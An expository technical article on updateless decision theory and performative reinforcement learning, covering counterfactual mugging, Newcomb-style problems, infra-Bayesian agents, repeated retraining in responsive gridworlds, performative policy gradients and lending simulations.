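The training process can select the policy an updateless agent would choose without producing an agent that reasons updatelessly. After a successful search in counterfactual mugging, the trained agent might consist of a single number, p = 1, stored for the input "heads". When Omega asks for payment, the agent looks up the number and pays, without any beliefs about coins or predictors. McAllister's algorithm similarly separates choosing a policy from carrying it out, because once it has stored f*, it needs no further expected-utility calculations.

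The difference between a stored answer and a way of reasoning matters in situations outside training. An agent that can run Wei Dai's calculation can apply it to a new kind of predictor. A trained network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises, which its return in training doesn't determine. Two networks might both pay Omega in every training episode, one because it has learned to compute what Omega would have done on tails, and the other because it pays whenever anyone asks. Only the first would refuse to pay a stranger who offers nothing however the coin lands.

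REINFORCE can create a conflict in the other direction. Suppose a network already reasons updatelessly and pays Omega. Each payment earns less than a refusal would have, so the updates make paying less probable, whatever reasoning produced it. REINFORCE would gradually train this network out of its updateless behaviour in the cases it meets, even though the network's average return would fall from 4.5 to 0.

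### How much to know before choosing

An agent that chooses its policy before it knows anything may choose a foolish one. Abram Demski examined this problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) and proposed an agent that uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy specifies how to act on the better beliefs.

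This works for a version of counterfactual mugging in which the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. If the digit takes too long to compute in the first stage, the agent still regards both answers as possible when it chooses its policy, and it chooses to pay. It also one-boxes against a predictor with less computing power than it has, if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice.

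Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The result depends on how long the first stage lasts, which the method doesn't specify. The agent chooses its policy while its beliefs are still chaotic if the stage is too short, and has already computed the digit and refuses to pay if it is too long. In a later comment, Demski says that an AI system that updates too little could hand control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much could lose valuable cooperation.

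In the same discussion, Martín Soto argues that the problem has no general solution. To choose the right moment, the agent would have to know which information it should update on, and working that out may require taking in information it should have ignored. Soto concludes that one has to study particular priors and kinds of problem. The argument is about agents that could face any problem, so some stopping points may still work well in practice.

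The same choice arises in another form in policy search. Whoever designs the training decides which facts vary between episodes, and so which facts the search can be updateless about. The designer has to judge which alternatives deserve weight, because the search can't determine that.

Demski's method also has a known failure, the Troll Bridge problem. A troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as an experiment. Crossing on purpose is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and crossing as an experiment is worth 0. By Demski's proof sketch, the agent eventually proves that crossing leads to 0, and from then on it crosses only when it experiments. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the proof. An action-value learner that starts out avoiding the bridge would get stuck for a simpler reason, since all its crossings would be experiments and earn 0. Comparing whole policies would find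 the payoff of 10 if one of the candidates crossed on purpose.

### Whether a good policy can require an irrational act

Causal decision theorists can accept all these calculations and still deny that the agent should pay or one-box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and payoffs of $1,000 and $1 million, the rational choice is to take both boxes, because that guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. On his view, the disagreement is about whether the success of a pattern of behaviour makes each act within it rational.

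Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes the other side and defends a causal decision theory that selects policies instead of acts. One objection is that an agent cannot choose its policy, since the policy is what makes the choice. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of problem-action pairs, so an agent that is free to choose each action is free to choose the policy. Another objection is that the theory changes the problem. A causal agent that expected to meet a predictor would turn itself into a one-boxer, but many philosophers think this is irrelevant to what it should do once the boxes are in front of it. James Joyce, for example, holds that such an agent can only wish it had the one-boxer's options. Barnett answers that choosing to one-box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent that one-boxes.

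The objection about control is weak against policy search, because the training process does set the policy. The search can also find the policy that earns most whether or not each act it prescribes is rational. Schwarz could agree that this is the right policy to install and still maintain that it makes the agent act irrationally when the box is full. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a similar compromise, which keeps the updateless recommendations but presents them as cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory proper.

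Threats raise the same issue without an unusual predictor. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would only leave her worse off, so it is irrational under standard game theory, even though Bob would not have stolen from someone sure to do so. *Updateless Decision Theory* endorses the threat if people seldom steal from those who follow through, because Alice then rarely has to carry it out. If Bob knows Alice's policy before an episode begins, she would learn to let the theft go under REINFORCE, but could learn to retaliate under a search that included Bob's reaction.

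### An agent that plans for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues based their agent on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world. An infra-Bayesian agent can average over hypotheses, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, but it can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It then judges each policy by its performance under the hypothesis in the set that is worst for that policy.

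Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a return function f the value λE[f] + b, where E is the average under μ. The offset makes the theory relevant to updatelessness. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian agent discards them and rescales the probabilities of the rest, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent adds the expected return of the excluded histories to b, so it still counts toward the value.

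In counterfactual mugging, for example, suppose that the agent stores a separate evaluation of each candidate policy. After it observes heads, the tails branch contributes an offset of ½ × 10 = 5 to paying and 0 to refusing. The heads branch contributes −½ to paying and 0 to refusing. Paying therefore scores 4.5 and refusing scores 0, the same as before the toss, so the agent pays.

Aryal and colleagues did not report a test of this kind. Their implementation handles only problems without states, and in their version of Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing before it chooses. The agent's rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the theoretical optimum at each level of predictor accuracy. Since the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, the worst case was the same as the average, so any agent that maximised V(π, π) would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues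 state that the approach also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

The worst-case rule made a difference only in the other experiments, where rewards did not depend on the policy. In one, the better of two arms carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some worlds. When nearly all worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret (the shortfall from the best policy) was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

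In counterfactual mugging, Omega's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a branch that didn't happen. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create infra-Bayesianism, said in a discussion of an earlier form of the approach that it was unclear how any agent could discover this from observation. An agent can test the dependence if it can make commitments that Omega responds to, and Kosoy was not convinced that a sophisticated agent has to solve the problem without such commitments. A search that deploys different policies in turn gets its evidence in a similar way, because each deployment serves as a commitment that Omega can read.

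Kosoy has also described a case where infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory, would depart from updatelessness. Its agent would one-box in a repeated transparent Newcomb problem. But suppose the agent first presses button A or button B and then faces opaque boxes, and Omega fills the large one only if the agent would one-box whichever button it had pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but the infra-Bayesian agent might take both boxes. It regards a version of itself that pressed the unintended button as "not really me", and so as unpredictable.

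To apply policy search to the same example, suppose the agent always presses A, one-boxes with probability a after A, and would one-box with probability b after B. Omega fills the box with probability ab. With the usual payoffs, the policy is worth 10ab + 5(1 − a). The derivative with respect to b is 10a, which comes entirely from the response term because the agent never presses B. REINFORCE receives no data about B, so it never changes b. A learner that follows the total gradient from a = b = ½ first raises b, which makes it worthwhile to raise a, and it ends up one-boxing for a return of 10. If a and b both start at 0.1, however, a falls to zero before b rises enough to make raising a worthwhile, and the learner settles on taking both boxes for a return of 5.

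## A gridworld retrained after every deployment

When a deployed system changes the data it was trained on, developers usually retrain it on the new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues studied where repeated retraining leads. One of their examples is a forecast that partly fulfils itself, as when a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. A feature x is +1 or −1, the forecaster announces a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is then ½ + (μ + εθ)x. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Retraining fits the probabilities that the current forecasts bring about, so the next θ is 0.1 + 0.3θ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and settles at about 0.143, which gives the stable forecast. When x is +1, this forecast is 64.3%, which matches the true probability it brings about. The optimal forecast,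 which has the smallest expected squared error, has θ = 0.25. For the same x, it is 75% when the true probability is 67.5%, because exaggerating makes the outcome easier to predict.

Retraining converged here because shifting θ by one unit shifted the retrained θ by only 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever this factor, ρ, is below 1. They bound ρ using the sensitivity of the data to the model and the shape of the loss function. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

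### The gridworld

Mandal and colleagues extended this analysis to reinforcement learning and tested it on a gridworld, a board on which an actor moves one cell at a time towards a goal. The learner proposes a direction in each cell. Followers can accept it or override it with another direction, and the majority decides. Everyone receives 1 when the actor reaches the goal, −0.01 for an ordinary cell, −0.02 for a slightly worse kind and −0.5 for a hazardous one. A follower that intervenes also loses 0.05.

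The followers are part of the learner's environment, and they respond to its whole policy. Each follower has its own altered map, in which every cell except the start and goal has a 30% chance of being given a new random type. Given the learner's policy, the simulation computes the best action values for each follower on its own map and averages them over the followers. It then draws their joint response with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the averaged value. A larger β concentrates the probability on the highest-valued response, so a small change in the learner's policy can flip an override. Because the maps are wrong, some overrides are useless or harmful.

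### Retraining step by step

The learner starts with a policy that would be nearly optimal if nobody intervened. Each round then has four steps.

1. The learner deploys its current policy, and the followers respond.
2. It observes the resulting transition probabilities P and rewards r.
3. It solves this environment as if it were fixed. The unknowns are the numbers d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The learner maximises Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)², subject to the condition that the visits are possible under P.
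4. Its next policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ d(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The penalty with weight λ is there to make the solution change gradually. Without it, a tiny change in the rewards could move all the probability from one action to another, which could cause a large response from the environment.

The convergence theorem assumes that the environment is not too sensitive. If two deployed policies have visit counts d and d′, their rewards may differ by at most ε_r‖d − d′‖ and their transition probabilities by at most ε_p‖d − d′‖. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

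λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Retraining converges quickly when λ is well above this threshold. With λ at twice the threshold and γ = 0.9, d is within 0.01 of its limit after about 30 deployments.

The earlier example with actions a and b shows what λ does. There, a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ when the deployed policy takes a with probability θ. Solving step 3 by hand gives

next θ = ½ − cθ, with c = ε(1 − γ)/λ

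or zero if that is negative. With c = ½, a learner that starts at zero deploys 0, ½, ¼, ⅜ and 5/16, and approaches ⅓. With c above 1, it ends up alternating between 0 and ½ from almost any start. Retraining therefore converges here once λ exceeds ε(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the theorem demands a λ 240,000 times larger, so it is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to choosing λ.

### Why the limit is stable but seldom optimal

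Step 3 varies the policy while holding P and r at their latest values, so it changes only the first argument of V(π, π′). A policy that retraining leaves unchanged is therefore the best reply to the environment it produces, apart from the effect of the penalty. The learner observes the followers' response after every deployment but never uses it to predict the next one.

In the Newcomb bandit, retraining without a penalty converges to two-boxing after the first deployment, and the learner earns 5 instead of 10. In the example with a and b, retraining with the penalty converges to θ = ⅓, which earns ½ + ε/9. The optimal policy earns ½ + ε/8, and the unpenalised stable policy earns ½. The penalty improves the return in this example only by luck, because it favours even mixing and the optimal policy is mixed.

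Mandal and colleagues bound the loss. Let ε now be the larger of the two sensitivities and A the number of actions. For a suitable λ, retraining reaches a policy whose return falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times the larger of

S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(14/3) and Sε / (1 − γ)⁴

The loss shrinks to zero as the response weakens, but slowly. Making the environment eight times less sensitive reduces the first expression only fourfold. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor alone multiplies that expression by about 46,000, so the bound is informative only when the environment barely responds. According to Chen and Huang, all the retraining methods before theirs aimed at stable policies; a few newer algorithms aim at the optimal policy instead.

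### What the experiments measured

Mandal and colleagues ran the gridworld for 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.9 and tracked how much the visit counts changed between rounds. With λ = 1, retraining did not settle when the followers' response was very sharp (β = 200). With β = 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it settle faster.

A second set of runs used a single gradient step in step 3 instead of the full solution. Retraining converged for small step sizes, fastest near 1/λ, and diverged for large ones. In a third set of runs, the learner had to estimate the environment from sampled trajectories of up to 100 moves. Over 20 random seeds, more trajectories per round brought it closer to the stable policy. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories, optimising directly on the samples worked better than first estimating P and r.

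These results support the theory's account of when retraining settles. They show little about how far the policy it settles on falls short of the optimal one, because the experiments compared results only with the previous round, the stable policy or the best reply to the current followers.

The theorem's threshold grows with the number of states, which rules out large problems. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replaced that number with the number of features needed to describe states and actions, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Their guarantee also requires the transitions to be insensitive enough to the deployed policy, however large λ is.

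### Followers that adjust gradually

So far the followers have adapted fully before the learner collects its data, but people usually take longer. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. Its version of the gridworld has a single follower, whose policy is a weighted average of its new response, with weight w, and its previous policy. Three deployments of the same policy take the follower 39% of the way to its eventual response when w is 0.15, and 87.5% of the way when w is 0.5.

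A learner that retrains after every deployment is then responding to a follower who is still adapting. It can instead keep each policy for k deployments and retrain only on samples from the last one, but this discards the earlier samples. Rank and colleagues' own method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, pools samples from all k deployments and takes v times as many from each deployment as from the one before. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, the shares are about 30%, 33% and 37%, so for the same total, no deployment has to supply more than about 37% of the samples that the delayed method needs from its last one. As k grows, this figure falls towards (v − 1)/v, or about 9%. The guarantee requires the environment to change slowly, because otherwise the older samples would not reflect how followers now behave.

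In experiments with 1,000 trajectories per deployment and 20 trials, the mixed method settled fastest for both values of w, even though it retrained only a third as often as the simplest method. Its advantage is less noise. Samples from successive deployments also show the direction the follower is moving, but the method averages over that movement instead of extrapolating it. Like the other methods, it aims for a stable policy.

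### Mixtures of policies

If the environment's response can jump as the policy changes, there may be no stable policy, as when Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose. Even when a stable policy exists, it can be hard to compute. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable predictive model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient algorithm is known for that problem.

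For prediction, randomising removes both obstacles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves this for any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data it receives. If one of the models the algorithm deployed is drawn at random for each use, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, with no assumption about how people respond. The proof is short because regret and stability have nearly the same definition. Both compare the deployed models with a fixed model on the data that the deployed models produced.

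In reinforcement learning, a rival policy would also visit different states, so data from the deployed policies do not show how it would have performed. Mandal therefore distinguishes two standards. *Global* stability compares a mixture's return with the return a rival would actually get in the environments the mixture produces. *Local* stability weights the rival's advantage in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state. For a single policy, local stability is the same as stationarity of the direct term, meaning that no small change to the policy improves the return to first order while the environment stays fixed.

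Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability under any response, including a discontinuous one. In each state it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η w(s) Q(s, a)), where Q is the action value under the deployed policy, w(s) is the share of discounted time spent in s, and η is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After T deployments, the local gap of the mixture is at most

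√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²

For 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, this bound falls to a tenth of the largest possible return after about 170,000 deployments. Like the direct term, the update uses only action values and visit shares, so it cannot account for the environment's response to the policy.

### The survival chain

In some environments, not even a mixture is globally stable. In Mandal's counterexample, which the AI model Fable 5 generated, an agent has to survive a series of stages. If it survives them all, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and if it fails at any stage, it receives nothing. At each stage the agent takes action 1 or action 2. In version A of the environment, action 1 is safe and action 2 is risky; in version B it is the other way round. The agent always faces the version in which it is less likely to survive under its deployed policy.

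If there are two stages and the risky action is always fatal, a policy that takes action 1 with probabilities y₁ and y₂ survives version A with probability y₁y₂ and version B with probability (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂). The product of these two survival probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most ¼, and no policy can do better than ¼ once the environment has responded.

In an equal mixture of two policies, one takes action 1 with probability 0.51 at both stages and the other with probability 0.49. The first brings about version B and the second version A, and each survives with probability 0.49², or about 0.240. Averaged over the two versions, each action is safe half the time at every stage, so a rival policy that changes its choice at only one stage would survive with probability ½ × 0.49 = 0.245, an improvement of about 0.005. The local gap, which adds up the gains at the two stages,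 is about 0.01 in survival probability. It shrinks to zero as 0.51 and 0.49 approach ½.

A rival that always takes action 1 is certain to survive version A and never survives version B, so its average is ½ and the global gap is about 0.26. Other mixtures also have a gap. In either version, exactly one of the two rivals "always 1" and "always 2" survives, so one of them must average at least ½ over the versions that a mixture brings about, while the mixture itself survives with probability at most ¼. With γ = 0.9, surviving is worth 8.1, so the gap is at least 2.

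The local test misses this because survival probabilities multiply. In version A, even mixing gives a survival probability of ¼. Correcting one stage raises it to ½, and correcting both raises it to 1. In version B, the same changes reduce it to 0. Averaged over the versions, changing one stage leaves survival at ¼, while changing both raises it to ½.

But no learner could achieve that gain, because one that deployed "always 1" would face version B and never survive. A learner that tested the nearly even mixture against recorded environments would always find another policy that looked twice as good, even though the mixture is close to optimal.

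Mandal recovers an approximate form of global stability by assuming that, for every state and action, the transition probabilities stay within a total distance ω of some fixed reference. A version of the algorithm without the weights w(s) then reaches a global gap of at most γω/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that vanishes with more deployments. For γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.01, the first term is 9, and the largest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is weak unless the transitions hardly respond to the policy. If only the rewards respond, as in the bandits of earlier sections, ω is zero, so the first term is zero too.

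### When a stable policy is a reasonable aim

Stability is an attractive goal mainly for practical reasons. To measure the response, a developer has to deploy policies that differ from its current best guess and wait for people to adapt to each. Retraining requires no such deployments. The developer always deploys the best reply to the latest data, apart from the effect of the penalty, and can find it with ordinary reinforcement-learning software.

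Deployments may be the scarce resource. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. For predictive models with d parameters and a convex loss, their algorithm finds a mixture within ε of stability in roughly d log(1/ε) deployments. Earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/ε. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better at high accuracy. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

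A stable policy also gives a team no reason to change it after retraining. In the example with a and b, a team that retrained on records from the optimal policy would abandon it, because b earns more reward than a in those records. To keep the optimal policy, the team has to reject the action that seems better in the data, much as an updateless agent has to keep paying Omega. In the forecasting example, the stable forecast is also the one that tells people their true chances, which a public forecaster might reasonably value above a smaller squared error.

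How much return this sacrifices depends on the response. *Performative Prediction* shows that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the sensitivity of the data, provided the loss function is sufficiently curved, so the choice between them matters little when the response is weak. When the response is strong, the only stable policy can be the worst one, as in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes a prediction problem in which retraining is guaranteed to converge, because ρ lies between ½ and 1, but it converges to the model with the highest expected loss.

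## Bank lending and the full performative gradient

To find the optimal policy rather than a stable one, a learner needs to know how the environment will change when the policy changes. Basu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that decides which loan applicants to approve.

Each applicant has a credit score, and scores in the population follow a normal distribution with mean μ. The bank approves people who score above a threshold θ. (Basu and colleagues smooth this rule, so that the probability of approval rises gradually around θ.) The bank gains money if a borrower repays and loses money on a default, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Let U(θ, μ) be the expected profit per applicant. The share of applicants the bank approves, g, also changes the population's later scores:

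next μ = (1 − β)μ + β f(g)

The function f converts an approval rate g into a mean score μ, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly scores move. If the bank keeps its threshold fixed at θ, μ settles at a level μ\*(θ) where μ = f(g). A bank that fits its threshold to today's applicants maximises U(θ, μ₀), where μ₀ is today's mean score, whereas the optimal threshold maximises U(θ, μ\*(θ)). In a simulation with β = 0.5, the two thresholds earned different average profits over 20 runs.

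Basu and colleagues require only that f be bounded, so approvals could raise or lower scores. Suppose approvals raise scores, perhaps because borrowers build up a repayment record. Let scores be in standard deviations above the break-even point, let the expected profit on a loan equal the borrower's score, and let f(g) = g − ½. With a sharp threshold, the best rule for any fixed population is θ = 0, which approves everyone above break-even. The mean score then settles at 0, and the bank approves half its applicants and earns about 0.40 per applicant.

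At the optimal threshold of about −0.9, the bank approves 90% of applicants, some at an expected loss, but the mean score rises to 0.4 and the profit to 0.54. If the bank refitted its threshold to these applicants, it would go back to θ = 0. Its profit would rise to 0.63 at first, then fall to 0.40 as scores fell.

The total slope of the profit shows which way to move:

total slope = ∂U/∂θ + ∂U/∂μ × dμ\*/dθ

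At θ = 0, the direct term ∂U/∂θ is zero. A higher mean raises profit at a rate of 0.5, and a higher threshold lowers the mean at a rate of 0.66, so the response term is about −0.33. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 therefore eventually adds about 0.03 to profit.

### The performative policy gradient theorem

Researchers first followed such gradients in prediction. Izzo, Ying and Zou introduced *performative gradient descent* in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. According to Chen and Huang, the method converges to a stationary point of the loss, where no small change to the model lowers the loss to first order after accounting for the data's reaction.

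The theorem of Basu and colleagues does the same for reinforcement learning. Let P and r be the transition probabilities and rewards under the deployed policy, and let Aₜ be the return from time t onward minus the value of the state at time t. The total gradient is then

∇V(π, π) = E[ Σ γᵗ { Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Aₜ ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) } ]

The first term is the usual score term from REINFORCE, and it is the whole of the direct term.

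The second term measures how each transition's log probability changes with θ and weights that change by the return that followed. In Transparent Newcomb, for example, we can treat the predictor's choice to fill the box or leave it empty as a transition from a starting state. The box is full with probability p, so the slope of the log probability is 1/p for a full box and −1/(1 − p) for an empty one. The returns are 15 − 5p and 5, respectively. Averaging over the two transitions gives (15 − 5p) − 5 = 10 − 5p, which is the response term of that problem.

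The third term covers rewards that change even when the state and action stay the same. In the Newcomb bandit, it makes up the whole response term, which is 10.

Basu and colleagues' printed theorem contains a slip. It weights the second term by the average advantage of the action, q(s, a) − V(s), which does not depend on the next state. The probabilities of the possible next states always sum to 1, so with that weight their changes cancel and the term averages to zero. The paper's algorithm weights the term by the sampled return instead, as in the formula above, which gives the correct slope.

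### Where the extra derivatives come from

The algorithm, Performative Policy Gradient or PePG, repeats four steps.

1. Deploy the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories from the environment it brings about.
2. Compute the return from each step onward and subtract a neural network's estimate of the state's value, which gives Aₜ.
3. Combine the slopes of log π, log P and r as in the theorem, and average over the batch.
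4. Move θ a small step in the resulting direction and refit the value network to the new returns.

Everything in step 3 can be computed from the trajectories except the slopes of log P and r, which cannot be estimated from data collected under a single policy. PePG assumes that these two slopes are known.

In their theoretical analysis, Basu and colleagues use an assumed formula to derive how rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy. The policy has one parameter for each state and action. Within fixed limits, the reward for an action is a constant ξ times its parameter, so the reward's slope is ξ. The transition probabilities belong to an exponential family, meaning that each is proportional to the exponential of a parameter times a known feature of the next state. A real bank would have no such formula, so it would need a model of how applicants respond, based on either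 economic theory or records of several earlier policies.

Basu and colleagues also tested PePG on the gridworld in which followers can override the learner's moves, but do not say how they obtained the two slopes. They could have computed them from the simulation, since its code contains the followers' response rule. Each run used an 8 × 8 board, one follower and 1,000 rounds of 100 trajectories, and they repeated it with 20 random seeds. PePG reached a value of about 18, and a version with a bonus for random behaviour reached about 11. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, and mixed delayed retraining improved little.

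These values are hard to interpret. The reward in the gridworld is at most 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the total cannot exceed 10. A value of 18 must be on some other scale, so the experiment supports at most the ranking of the methods. PePG also never settled, as its visit shares kept changing by about 0.01 per round, while those of repeated retraining changed by less than 10⁻¹⁴.

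### How much the guarantee promises

In the abstract of their paper, Basu and colleagues state that PePG converges to optimal policies. The theorem behind this is much weaker. For the exponential family, it shows that after enough rounds the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by at most a small ε plus an error of about

R_max / (1 − γ)

where every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. Values therefore lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), and the error is half of that range. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy worth 0 satisfies the guarantee even if the optimal policy is worth 10. If the optimal policy is worth 0 or less, every policy satisfies it.

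For other smooth responses, the remaining error is

(1 + C)(L_r + L_P R_max) / (1 − γ)²

L_r and L_P measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. C is at least 1 and is larger when the learner's policies rarely visit the states that the optimal policy visits. With the same numbers and C = 1, this error is below 10 only if L_r + L_P is below 0.05. So the guarantee is informative only when the environment barely responds, and a stable policy is usually close to optimal then anyway. The proof also assumes that the learner follows the exact slope.

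None of this shows that PePG performs badly. If it correctly models how the environment responds to the policy, its updates move the policy in the right direction on average, and it would learn to one-box in the Newcomb bandit.

### Measuring the slope across deployments

Chen and Huang avoid the need for a model by measuring the total gradient. Their method is *zeroth-order*, which means that it uses only the values of policies and no derivatives. Around the current policy π it picks N random directions uᵢ, deploys a slightly different policy on either side along each, and computes

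estimated slope = S(A − 1) / (2Nδ) × Σ [ V(π + δuᵢ, π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ, π − δuᵢ) ] uᵢ

S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a small distance. Each direction has length 1, and its entries sum to zero in every state, so the altered probabilities still add up to 1. The learner also keeps every probability above a minimum larger than δ, so none becomes negative. Each policy's value is measured in the environment that the policy produces, so the difference in value includes the environment's response. With one state and two actions, this is the finite-difference learner that one-boxes in the Newcomb bandit.

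The learner then takes a *Frank-Wolfe* step. In each state it finds the action with the highest estimated slope and moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards choosing that action as often as the minimum probabilities allow.

Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation with five states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The reward for an action equals the policy's probability of taking it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. A policy that chooses evenly among the actions receives ¼ per step, for a discounted total of 5, while one that always takes the same action receives 1 per step, for a total of 20. Retraining and the zeroth-order method both started from the even policy. That policy is stable because all actions give the same reward while it is deployed, so retraining never left it. The zeroth-order method moved away and reached higher values.

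The learner moved away from the even policy partly because it used Frank-Wolfe steps. The four actions are interchangeable in this simulation, so by symmetry the total gradient at the even policy is also zero. A learner whose steps were proportional to the gradient would have stayed there, apart from numerical error. A Frank-Wolfe step is the same size however small the estimated gradient is, so tiny errors were enough to move the learner towards one of the actions.

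### When regularization has to dominate the response

Following the total gradient can still lead to a poor policy, as in the coordination game against a copy. To rule this out, Chen and Huang *regularize* the problem by adding a bonus of −λ log π(a | s) each time the agent takes an action. The bonus is larger for improbable actions, so it favours policies that mix, and λ sets its strength. They prove that if λ is large enough relative to the environment's response, every stationary point is an optimal policy for the regularized return. Their method can then get within any error ε of this optimum. The number of policy evaluations it needs grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many.

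For a single choice with no later states, the condition reduces to

λ ≥ 4√A ε_r + S_r

The sensitivity ε_r is the largest ratio of a change in the rewards to the change in the policy that caused it, with both measured as Euclidean distances. S_r measures how quickly the slope of the rewards changes, and is zero when the rewards are linear in the policy.

In the Newcomb bandit, raising p by a small amount h changes both rewards by 10h, a distance of 10√2 h. It changes the two probabilities by h and −h, a distance of √2 h. So ε_r = 10, and λ must be at least 40√2, or about 57. (Chen and Huang assume rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing the payoffs by 15 lowers the required λ to about 3.8 but leads to the same policy.)

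The regularized return is 5 + 5p plus λ times the entropy of the choice, and it is highest at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−5/λ))

For λ = 57, the guaranteed optimum one-boxes about 52% of the time and earns 7.6, barely more than the 7.5 from tossing a coin. The stable policy under the same bonus one-boxes 48% of the time and earns 7.4, so at this weight the bonus almost eliminates the difference between the two policies.

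Less regularization is enough for the bandit. Its regularized return has a single peak for every positive λ, so a learner following the total gradient would also reach the optimum with λ = 1. It would then one-box 99.3% of the time and earn 9.97. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Chen and Huang's own test violates it. In that test, the even policy is stationary but not optimal, even for the regularized return, and the condition would rule this out.

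Some regularization is useful when learners could otherwise settle on an inferior choice. In the coordination game, where B is the inferior choice, a weight of 0.65 is enough to prevent this, and the regularized optimum still chooses A more than 99% of the time. The general condition requires a weight of about 8.9. At that weight, the optimum chooses A only 53% of the time and earns 0.79, less than the payoff of 1 from always choosing B.

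In problems with many states, sometimes no weight is large enough to meet the condition, because the bonus also raises the possible value of each state, which makes shifts in the transitions matter more as λ grows. For 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the condition can hold only if the transition probabilities change by less than about a twenty-millionth of the change in the policy. Like the threshold for retraining, the condition comes from a worst-case proof and gives little information about which weight will work in a given problem.

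### A lending simulation with both learners

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, compared REINFORCE and PePG in a more detailed model of lending. They built a population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women from a public income dataset, in which the men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays becomes richer. Each approval temporarily makes further applications from the borrower's group more likely, and wealthier groups apply more often. For each of ten random seeds, both learners trained for 1,000 episodes and then kept learning during 3,000 episodes of deployment.

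When the bank optimized only for profit, REINFORCE earned 1.09 million in the simulator's units and PePG earned 7.50 million. REINFORCE ended up approving nearly everyone, and a fixed rule of approving everyone earned a similar 1.13 million. That rule treated men and women alike, but men's wealth grew about ten times as fast under it because men, the richer group, applied more often and so received more loans.

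Palit and colleagues also gave the bank six objectives that combined profit with fairness between men and women. PePG earned more and left a smaller wealth gap under all six, but some of these wins mean little. Under the objective of raising the poorer group's wealth, men's wealth grew 10.2 times as fast as women's with REINFORCE, and 0.10 times as fast with PePG. Palit and colleagues count the second ratio as closer to 1, but it means women's wealth grew about 10 times as fast as men's, which is about as lopsided as the REINFORCE result.

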